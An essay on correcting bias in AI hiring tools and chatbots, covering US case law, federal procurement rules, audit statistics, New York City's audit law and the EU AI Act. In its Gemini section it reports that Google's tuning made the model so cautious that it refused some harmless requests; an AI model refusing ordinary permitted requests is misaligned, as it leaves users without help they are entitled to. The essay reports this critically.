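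The best answer is that the correction takes nothing from the candidate who loses the interview that he was entitled to. He has a claim to fair consideration of his qualifications, and the corrected ranking gives him that. He loses only an interview that he would have got through a mistake about Anna. Similarly, if a bank credited him with £50 of her money by mistake, it would have to take the money back out of his account, and his innocence wouldn't entitle him to keep it. His case would be stronger if he had already relied on the mistake, for instance by turning down another interview after the firm invited him.

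A more practical argument for the strict view is that people who make corrections can be wrong. An employer who simply wants more women, or fewer, can claim to be correcting an error. A flat ban on naming the trait is easy to apply and doesn't depend on the employer's honesty.

Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) shows how much legal force this view has in the United States. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 per cent of Black and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city was threatened with a lawsuit whether or not it used the results, and it threw them out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter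 who had passed then sued.

The trial court saw no racial discrimination, since everybody had taken the same test and nobody got a promotion. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had acted because of race, whatever its ultimate aim. Title VII allowed this only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. This standard fell between the firefighters' proposal, that avoiding disparate impact could never excuse race-based action, and the city's, that good faith was enough.

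New Haven had strong evidence that its exam results differed by race, but little evidence that the exams misjudged candidates. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it analysed the jobs. The city never asked for the technical report that would have helped show whether the exams were valid. The firm with the five-point error is in a much better position to justify a correction, because its assessors have shown that the model misjudges women.

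But the firm might still break the law by adding the points. Title VII separately prohibits employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. Kennedy said that New Haven would have violated this ban if it had rounded the scores after seeing them to make minority candidates' results look higher. A court would have to decide whether a model's score for a CV counts as a test result. If it does, the firm would be safer replacing the managers' ratings with the assessors' and retraining the model before the next round, because Kennedy accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to every group while designing it. The retrained model might rank Anna and Ben the same way the five-point correction does.

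Kennedy treated the two stages differently because candidates rely on a test once they have taken it. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, said he had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day and spent over $1,000, some of it to pay a neighbour to read the books onto tape. Such reliance is a good reason not to discard a sound exam afterwards, but it has less force for people who sent in a CV and never knew how the model would score it.

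Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that moving the correction to the design stage solves the problem. If an employer designs its hiring practices to reach the same result as a quota, he wrote, "Intentional discrimination is still occurring, just one step up the chain." His objection is right about an employer who keeps adjusting a model until it selects a target number of women. It doesn't apply to a firm that aims at accurate scores and would have made the same correction if the error had disadvantaged men.

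### Whether the uncorrected output is neutral

The case of Anna and Ben is easy because the assessors' ratings provide an agreed standard. Many disputes about correcting AI models are about which standard to use when people don't agree on one. Some people treat what a model learned as neutral, since nobody chose the pattern, and regard the developer's change as the bias. Others reply that people had already chosen the data, the labels and the objective. The second employer, for example, could have trained his model to predict how well people did the job rather than whether the old selectors had invited them.

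Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, a student note on recommendation algorithms, says companies shape what a system recommends mainly through its inputs and its objective. So an uncorrected score also results from human decisions, but the people who made them need not have had a view about the outcome. Someone who trains a model on all the firm's old CVs may not have thought about women at all, whereas someone who adds five points to women's scores has decided what those scores ought to be. Critics can reasonably worry that corrections let a few developers impose their opinions on millions of users. That is a reason to make corrections openly and let others check them, but it doesn't show that the uncorrected output is accurate.

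Whether an image model is neutral depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's doctors are men, but men make up 85 per cent of the doctors in a model's training pictures. If the model reproduces its data, 85 of every 100 doctors it draws will be men. A developer who lowers that number to 60 departs from the data to match the country. One who lowers it to 50 departs from both, perhaps to avoid suggesting that medicine is a man's job. It is fair to call the second change a bias if the pictures are supposed to represent the country's doctors, but less clearly fair if they illustrate a children's book about careers.

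### Whether leaving a bias in place only allows harm

Someone might accept that a model is biased and still think it safer to leave it alone. Many people believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, for example that killing is worse than letting die. If correcting a model does harm to men, while leaving it alone only allows harm to women, the firm would have a reason not to correct it even when the losses are equal.

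The fourth employer, who knowingly keeps a biased model, can't use this defence. He doesn't edit the model, but in every round he gives it the CVs, accepts its ranking and rejects the women. He does more than allow discrimination, just as a driver who knows his brakes are faulty and hits a cyclist does more than allow an accident.

Other people only allow the harm, such as a rival employer who hears about the bias and says nothing, or a consultant who found it but has no authority over the firm's hiring. The vendor contributes to new rejections if it sells another copy. With copies already running on customers' computers, it can only allow harm by failing to warn people, but its silence is worse than the rival's because it created the danger.

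The firm itself has to send out one list of invitations or another, and sending either is an act. Even if only the correction requires a new act, that can't decide whether Anna or Ben has the stronger claim, because it depends on the order in which somebody edited the code. If the five-point correction had been in the program from the start and an engineer proposed to delete it, deleting it would be the new act, and the same reasoning would favour keeping it.

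Companies that run chatbots are mostly in the fourth employer's position, because their own services produce each answer. Once they know that the answers are slanted, they can't call themselves bystanders. But a bad correction can add errors of its own, so making a correction isn't always better than making none.

### Gemini and Grok

In February 2024 Google temporarily stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, and wanted users who asked for football players, or for a person walking a dog, to see a range of people. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate, such as those with a particular historical setting.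 The model also became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explains that companies were rewriting users' prompts to compensate for training data that lacked diversity. That aim is defensible when a request doesn't specify who should be in the picture, but "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, does. Google's mistake resembles adding five points to every woman's score when only the netball players had lost any. Google made the correction deliberately, but according to Raghavan it didn't intend the inaccurate pictures.

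The incident with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began with an instruction that corrected no known error. For a few hours in May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish the prompts, change the review process and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily.

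A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives along with each user's message. Somebody writes it in words, as the first employer wrote the deduction. Unlike a conventional program, a language model doesn't apply the words exactly as written, so the author may not know what effect they will have. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, as saying that such models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". He thought changes to the prompt had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content, which he traced to the unfiltered online text that language models learn from. If he is right, the instruction and the training data together produced the output.

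The two companies differ in blame, as the earlier sections would suggest. Google had a reasonable aim but tested too little. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May apparently wanted a particular political answer and hid the change from the people who were supposed to review it. xAI is responsible for its weak controls even if nobody senior approved the change.

### The ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments

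President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy, which must be developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that models not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs under this second principle, unless the user asks for the judgments or can readily see them.

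The order cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, and blames training that put DEI before accuracy. The model sounds like Gemini, but Raghavan described a failure to foresee exceptions. Google did intend to show a range of people in general, but says it didn't intend the inaccurate pictures, so whether it "intentionally encoded" a judgment depends on which of these we mean.

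The ban largely doesn't cover a slant that a model learned without anyone intending it. For example, a model might describe one party's tax plans more warmly than the other's because most of its training text did. If it also gets facts wrong, the truth-seeking principle applies, whatever the cause. But if every sentence is true and only the tone and emphasis are slanted, nobody has intentionally encoded anything. An agency could still object that the model isn't a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, though the order's reference to manipulation suggests that someone must intend the result.

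Even a developer who discovers the slant and does nothing probably hasn't encoded it intentionally, because he keeps the model despite the slant, not because of it. But if he instructs the model to use a more even tone, he has to decide what counts as even, and a critic could call that an ideological judgment. Read this way, the ban makes it safer to leave a known bias than to correct it.

The exception for judgments that users can see reduces this problem. The order tells the government to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a developer can correct the tone and publish the instruction. This seems a sensible way to treat corrections in general, because users can argue with an instruction they can read. Nobody outside xAI could have objected to Grok's new prompt before it took effect.

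Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out how agencies should apply the order. This memo from the Office of Management and Budget, known as M-26-04, gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Every vendor of a language model must provide an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency needs more assurance, it can also ask about:

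- training that affects how factual the model is
- system prompts, especially instructions for questions on which the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results of bias tests, such as giving the model matched pairs of political prompts
- changes made by a vendor that didn't develop the model.

The tests can reveal a slant whether or not anyone intended it. The model that favours one party's tax plans would probably fail a test with matched prompts, even though its developer could truthfully say that he wrote no instruction about taxes. But requests for these tests are optional, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive data, such as the model's weights, where possible.

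### From intent to testing in 2026

Some agencies have since looked beyond developers' intentions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, calls for bias testing and a plan to reduce any bias found. It defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", with no mention of intent. But its definition of AI excludes simple rule-based systems. The letter would therefore not cover a conventional program that deducted points from women, even though intent would be easiest to prove in that case.

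The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, changed its approach during the year. The draft in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeated the ban on intentionally encoding judgments but left out the exception for judgments that users can see. If the ban were read literally, a vendor could have broken it even with a published instruction. The draft also let the government run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

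According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a revision in June kept the two principles, dropped the reference to DEI and required the government to give written notice before it could terminate a contract and charge the vendor for the costs. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points.

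The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it no longer includes the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps its right to test for bias and can suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must report, within seven days, any material change that increases bias. The clause is still partly provisional because a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

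"Reasonable efforts" is a standard of care, which suits learned bias better than a standard of intent. A vendor can fail it by never checking what its model learned, and correcting a slant no longer risks breaking a ban. But the government may test for bias and any "other factors" it chooses. Without a published standard, a vendor can't tell whether a low score reflects bias in its model or in the officials who wrote the test.

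The original wording is still in use elsewhere. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that gives military buyers contract templates for enforcing the order's principles. Compliance is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. A company may therefore have to answer for what it intended, for how carefully it worked, or for both, depending on which part of the government is buying.

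### Whose choice an AI tool makes

Separating intended slants from learned ones also matters for free speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media platforms moderate content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, discusses three ways of using an algorithm:

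- People decide to remove posts that support a certain candidate, and build an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects this, because the algorithm carries out a choice that people made.
- An algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. The constitutional position might be different here.
- The owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, and a language model determines what is hateful. Barrett asks whether a human being has then made an expressive choice at all.

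She left the third question open. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, also asked whether AI algorithms' decisions, which even the programmers may not understand, are as expressive as people's decisions.

Courts have since made some progress with the second case. Zhao reports that at least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's attempts to have their consumer-protection suits dismissed, and that some of the judges reasoned that a feed based only on users' behaviour reflects the users' choices and not the company's. Zhao suggests asking whether the system ranks videos by features of the videos themselves. The law professor Jack Balkin objects that such algorithms maximise engagement because people programmed them to, so they still serve human goals. Zhao answers that if showing people relevant material were a message, almost any way of sorting posts would count as speech.

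Zhao's test doesn't settle Barrett's third case, because a tool that looks for hateful posts does examine their content. The owners chose to exclude hatred, and that choice plainly reflects their own view. But suppose the model also removes posts in a dialect that it learned to associate with insults. The owners never held a view about the dialect, so although they would be responsible for failing to test the tool, it is hard to see these removals as something they meant to express.

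A company may want to describe the same output differently in different courts. If a state tries to regulate its model's rankings, the company has a reason to call them its own editorial judgment. If a rejected applicant alleges intentional discrimination, the company has a reason to say that the model learned the pattern by itself. Both claims can be true of different parts of a system, such as an instruction that somebody wrote and a penalty that nobody knew about. But a company that claims a particular pattern as its own expression can hardly also say that nobody there chose it.

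## What an audit has to look for

A company that denies choosing a biased pattern may be telling the truth, but its lists of accepted and rejected applicants won't show whether it is. To find out, an auditor has to find the step where the pattern arose.

Even so, most audits start with the lists. An outcome audit checks who received what decision, without examining how it was made. Each of the three employers interviewed 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which here is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

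Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the rule has widely shaped how auditors test hiring software, although the EEOC itself called it "merely a rule of thumb". The Justice Department's 2026 memo also attacks the guidelines that contain it. An employer who invites 50 of the men would have to invite 40 of the women to reach 0.8. All three employers fall ten interviews short, so an auditor can't use the ratio to distinguish them.

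The ratio also doesn't depend on how many people applied. A firm that interviews 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women scores 0.6, but if it drew eight names from the 20 at random, it would get three women or fewer about a third of the time. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) lists a measure that takes the number of applicants into account. It counts a result as unfair if it is more than two standard deviations (a measure of ordinary random variation) from what we would expect. The small firm's three women are only 0.9 standard deviations below the expected four, while the 30 women at each of the three employers are 2.9 below the expected 40. In a very large firm, a result can be close to equal by the ratio and still count as unfair by this measure. Inviting 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women gives a ratio of 0.96, but the shortfall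 is 2.8 standard deviations, so it is small but probably not due to chance.

### Tests that separate the three employers

A process audit checks the code, data, instructions and human steps that produced the decisions. An auditor can do some of this without access to the code, by submitting altered CVs.

If the auditor changes only the applicant's sex, the score at the first employer changes by exactly the size of the deduction. Joe Collier found the penalties at St George's in much the same way. The score at the second employer doesn't change, because the model never receives the applicant's sex. An employer who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that his model was fair.

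To find the second employer's bias, the auditor has to keep the qualifications the same and change features correlated with sex. If she replaces "netball" with a sport that men and women mention equally often, the score goes up. She can find words to try by checking which ones are much more common in women's applications. It helps to change many at once, since each may move the score only slightly. A changed score doesn't prove bias, since deleting ten years of experience would lower it too. She also needs reason to think that the feature has little to do with the job.

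Neither change affects the third employer's tool, whose shortlist of 40 men and 40 women has a ratio of 1.0. The auditor can find the bias only by comparing that list with the final one, which includes the manager's swaps. She can do this only if the firm saved the tool's list before he changed it.

| Test | Written rule | Learned model | Manager's swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio of the final list | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
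| Impact ratio of the program's own list | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Changing only the applicant's sex | Score changes | No change | No change |
| Replacing "netball" | No change | Score changes | No change |

Looking at each step separately also reveals biases that cancel out. Suppose a recruiter at the second firm notices that the shortlist is short of women and swaps ten of the men for ten women. The final ratio is now 1.0, but the model still marks down netball players, and the women she adds may not be the ones it marked down. Jung and colleagues cite Connecticut v. Teal (1982), in which the US Supreme Court held that one stage of a selection process can have a disparate impact on a group even if the whole process favours that group.

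These tests locate a bias but don't show what anybody intended. To find that out, an auditor needs documents and interviews. Kazim and colleagues would have auditors examine how a system was developed, including why the developers used certain features, and whether and when they checked for differences between groups. If the second employer's files contain such a check, dated before the first rejections, he can no longer say he didn't know.

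### Comparing people who are equally qualified

The three-employer example assumes that the men and women are equally qualified. A real auditor can't assume this, and she can't learn it from the impact ratio. Another firm might have 100 male candidates, 80 of them strong, and 100 female candidates, 40 of them strong. If it interviews 60 per cent of strong candidates and 10 per cent of weak ones, whatever their sex, it will interview 48 + 2 = 50 men and 24 + 6 = 30 women, so its ratio will also be 0.6.

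The standard solution is to compare men and women who are alike in every recorded respect. Statisticians call this "kitchen sink" regression, and it works badly on learned models. The second employer's model uses only the CV's features, so a man and a woman with the same features always get the same score. An analyst who controls for all the features, including "netball", will find no effect of sex. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias. He illustrates it with Griggs, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. Controlling for diplomas would reduce the racial gap in hiring, but the dispute was about whether the company should have required diplomas.

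Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression, which controls only for what the decision is supposed to be about. It has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including proxies, to predict the outcome that matters. In hiring, this might be how productive an applicant would be. The prediction is called R, for "risk", even when a high value is good.
2. Estimate how decisions depend on R and group membership alone, with an equation such as: chance of an interview = a(group) + b × R. The unjustified disparity is d = a(women) − a(men), the gap between women and men with the same R.
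3. Calculate how far d could change if the predictions in the first step were wrong by a given amount on average.

At the three employers, everyone has the same R, so d is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, which means a woman's chance is 20 percentage points lower than an equally qualified man's. At the firm with fewer strong women, d is zero. But the method doesn't measure how a disparity arose, so it can't distinguish between the three employers.

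The researchers tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they stop, which means patting down their outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. The researchers used about a million stops from the first two years to build a model of who carried weapons. They applied it to the 1.2 million stops from the last two years and compared how often officers frisked people of different races.

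| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians, compared with white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points |
| Risk of carrying a weapon only | About 15 points |

The gap nearly disappears in the middle row because that analysis controls for the reasons officers recorded, such as "furtive movements". These reasons were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly, so controlling for them wrongly treats them as valid grounds for a frisk. The last figure is higher than the first because the white pedestrians officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed, yet officers frisked them less often.

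The estimates of risk are rough, since only 1.7 per cent of frisks found a weapon and nobody knows what the people who weren't frisked were carrying. To test how much this matters, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 recorded circumstances of each stop and estimated the risks again. The estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points on average. Even if the original estimates were wrong by that much, the disparity would be at least 7.5 points for both groups.

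In hiring, the method will often be harder to use. Employers learn how productive people are only by hiring them, and may not have recorded their race or disability. In some fields, such as college admissions, people disagree about which outcome to predict. A single figure can also hide opposite effects. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more than low-risk Black pedestrians, but high-risk Hispanic pedestrians less than high-risk Black pedestrians, so which group was worse off depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels.

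The biggest danger for an employer is a biased measure of quality. If the second employer used the old selectors' invitations as the outcome to predict, R would be 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. Then d would be zero, and his model would seem to treat everyone on merit. An auditor therefore has to check this measure for bias before running the regression.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to detect

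*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that, with the right regulation, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than when people decide. A manager may lie about why he turned a woman down, or may sincerely give the wrong reason, and an auditor can test a model with altered CVs more easily than she can test him. She can also examine which outcome the model's builders chose to predict, what information they gave it and which past cases they trained it on.

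All of this depends on access that a rejected applicant doesn't have, since she sees only the decision. To test the effect of changing details on a CV, an auditor must be able to submit CVs and see their scores. To learn why "netball" carries a penalty, the auditor needs the training data and the definition of the outcome. The auditor can check whether the firm passed over a less biased model only if the firm kept the models it rejected. The firm must also have kept the version that was running when a particular woman applied, because a vendor may have changed the model since.

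Access also helps only if somebody uses it. Staff at St George's could have read the program, but the school still used it for four years. So the claim seems right about what a regulator with broad powers could do, but too optimistic about what happens without one.

The argument also applies to decisions people make after a program has run. The third employer's manager is easier to catch than one who works without a tool, because the neutral ranking is a record of what an even-handed selection could have looked like.

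### What New York City's law measures

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require audits of hiring software. An employer who uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. These audits are mandatory, unlike the bias tests that federal agencies may request under M-26-04.

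The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The calculations cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the name "disparate impact audit" because the law requires auditors to measure only one type of bias against a narrow set of groups.

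Comparing how many men and women score above the median can be misleading. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The law also sets no pass mark. The department's own example of a compliant audit is for a tool that scores "culture fit", and in it Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer has to publish that figure, but this law doesn't require the employer to do anything about it.

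The law treats the three employers very differently:

- The first needs no audit. The rule covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly works out which inputs to use and how much weight to give them, and here a person chose the deduction and its size. The program at St George's would have escaped for the same reason.
- The second needs an audit if he relies mainly on the model. He would have to publish a poor ratio, but could go on using the model as far as this law is concerned.
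- The third needs an audit only if the ranking counts for more than any other criterion, or if he uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the manager's opinion counts for more, the law doesn't apply.

An audit of the third employer's tool may not reveal the swaps. An audit of scores uses the tool's own scores, which are neutral. The rule is less clear about tools that select candidates. The rule's example counts women "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT" (the law's abbreviation for such a tool), a count that could reflect changes a person made later. Gerchick and colleagues take the audits to cover only automatic selection. They add that auditing a tool on its own is incomplete, because hiring usually involves several tools and people.

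A search for every available audit between July 2023 and November 2024 found 116, published in 44 reports and covering only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Slightly more than half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Employers may pool their data with other firms', so an audit on a company's website may contain little or nothing about that company's own applicants. One audit used invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator.

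The most common problem, found in 83 per cent of the audits, was that the calculations left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 are women, the selection rate for women is 45 / 120 = 0.375, and the ratio falls to 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues made the most pessimistic assumption of this kind for each group in turn, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

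### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of those calls never reached the department.

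Better call routing will help only so much, because the department relied on complaints, and a woman who loses an interview to the "netball" penalty doesn't know she has anything to complain about. Cunningham and Witt (2026) similarly say in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that violations of the law often come to light only through structured reviews. The Comptroller recommended more of these reviews, along with regular use of the city's own technology experts, whom the department had seldom consulted.

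The department accepted most of the recommendations, and it can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. It also has a larger budget, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, it covers any computational process whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, which seems broad enough to include the first employer's written rule. Using such a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim under the law,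 but courts can consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act covers more of the process than New York's law. It treats systems used in hiring as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and act against them, and must design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment.

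The amendment postponed the duties on data governance and human oversight but didn't change them, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

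Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, so a firm may be unable to check whether its model disadvantages disabled applicants. The amendment also adds Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that organisations using these systems may do so too, if strictly necessary to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination.

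The data duties fit the second employer well, since anyone who examined his old files would find the selectors' preference for men. They don't cover the first employer if his program only applies rules that people wrote, because the Act's recitals exclude such systems from its definition of AI. The oversight duty is meant to let people catch a system's mistakes, but the evidence on overrides suggests they do so unreliably. It also relies on the person as the safeguard, whereas at the third firm the person introduced the bias by overriding the tool. Ordinary equality law forbids what he did, but an inspector who checked only that somebody could override the tool would miss it.

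### A remedy for each origin

A firm that knows only its impact ratio may fix the wrong thing. Removing the sex field won't help the second employer, whose model never had one, and retraining the third employer's tool won't help because the tool is already neutral.

Worse, a firm can fix the ratio without fixing the bias. Suppose the third employer adds points to women's scores until the tool shortlists 50 women and 30 men. The manager swaps ten women for ten men as before, and the final list has 40 of each. An outcome audit would find nothing wrong, even though the tool favours women and the manager is still removing people because they are women. The numbers will stop matching as soon as he leaves.

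The written rule is the easiest to fix. The first employer can delete the deduction, run the old applications again and offer interviews to the ten women who should have had them. He should then repeat the tests with changed CVs, in case someone also wrote a deduction for a proxy, such as attending a women's college.

The learned model takes more work to fix because, as Amazon found, removing the known penalties may leave others. The second employer needs to retrain the model on a better measure of quality, such as independent assessors' ratings, or replace it with a different ranking, and then test the result in the same way. Deciding whom to compensate is also harder. A fair replacement might invite 40 women, only 18 of whom were among the original 30. The other 22 would then have some claim to an interview, although women lost only ten places to the bias. Offering all 22 an interview would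 be generous, but it would avoid guessing which ten lost their places.

The firm should limit the manager's discretion to make swaps, or record how he uses it. It could require a second person to approve each change, or allow changes only for reasons agreed in advance. Forbidding changes altogether would also stop a recruiter from adding a good applicant the tool has missed. Less drastically, the firm could save the tool's list and the final list, note who made each change and why, and regularly compare how each manager treats men and women in similar circumstances. It should also ask for reasons when people approve a list unchanged.

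The record is also useful if the third employer ever builds his own model. A model trained on the final lists will learn the manager's preference for men and keep applying it after the manager leaves. If the firm has kept the original lists, it can find the manager's swaps and keep them out of the training data.
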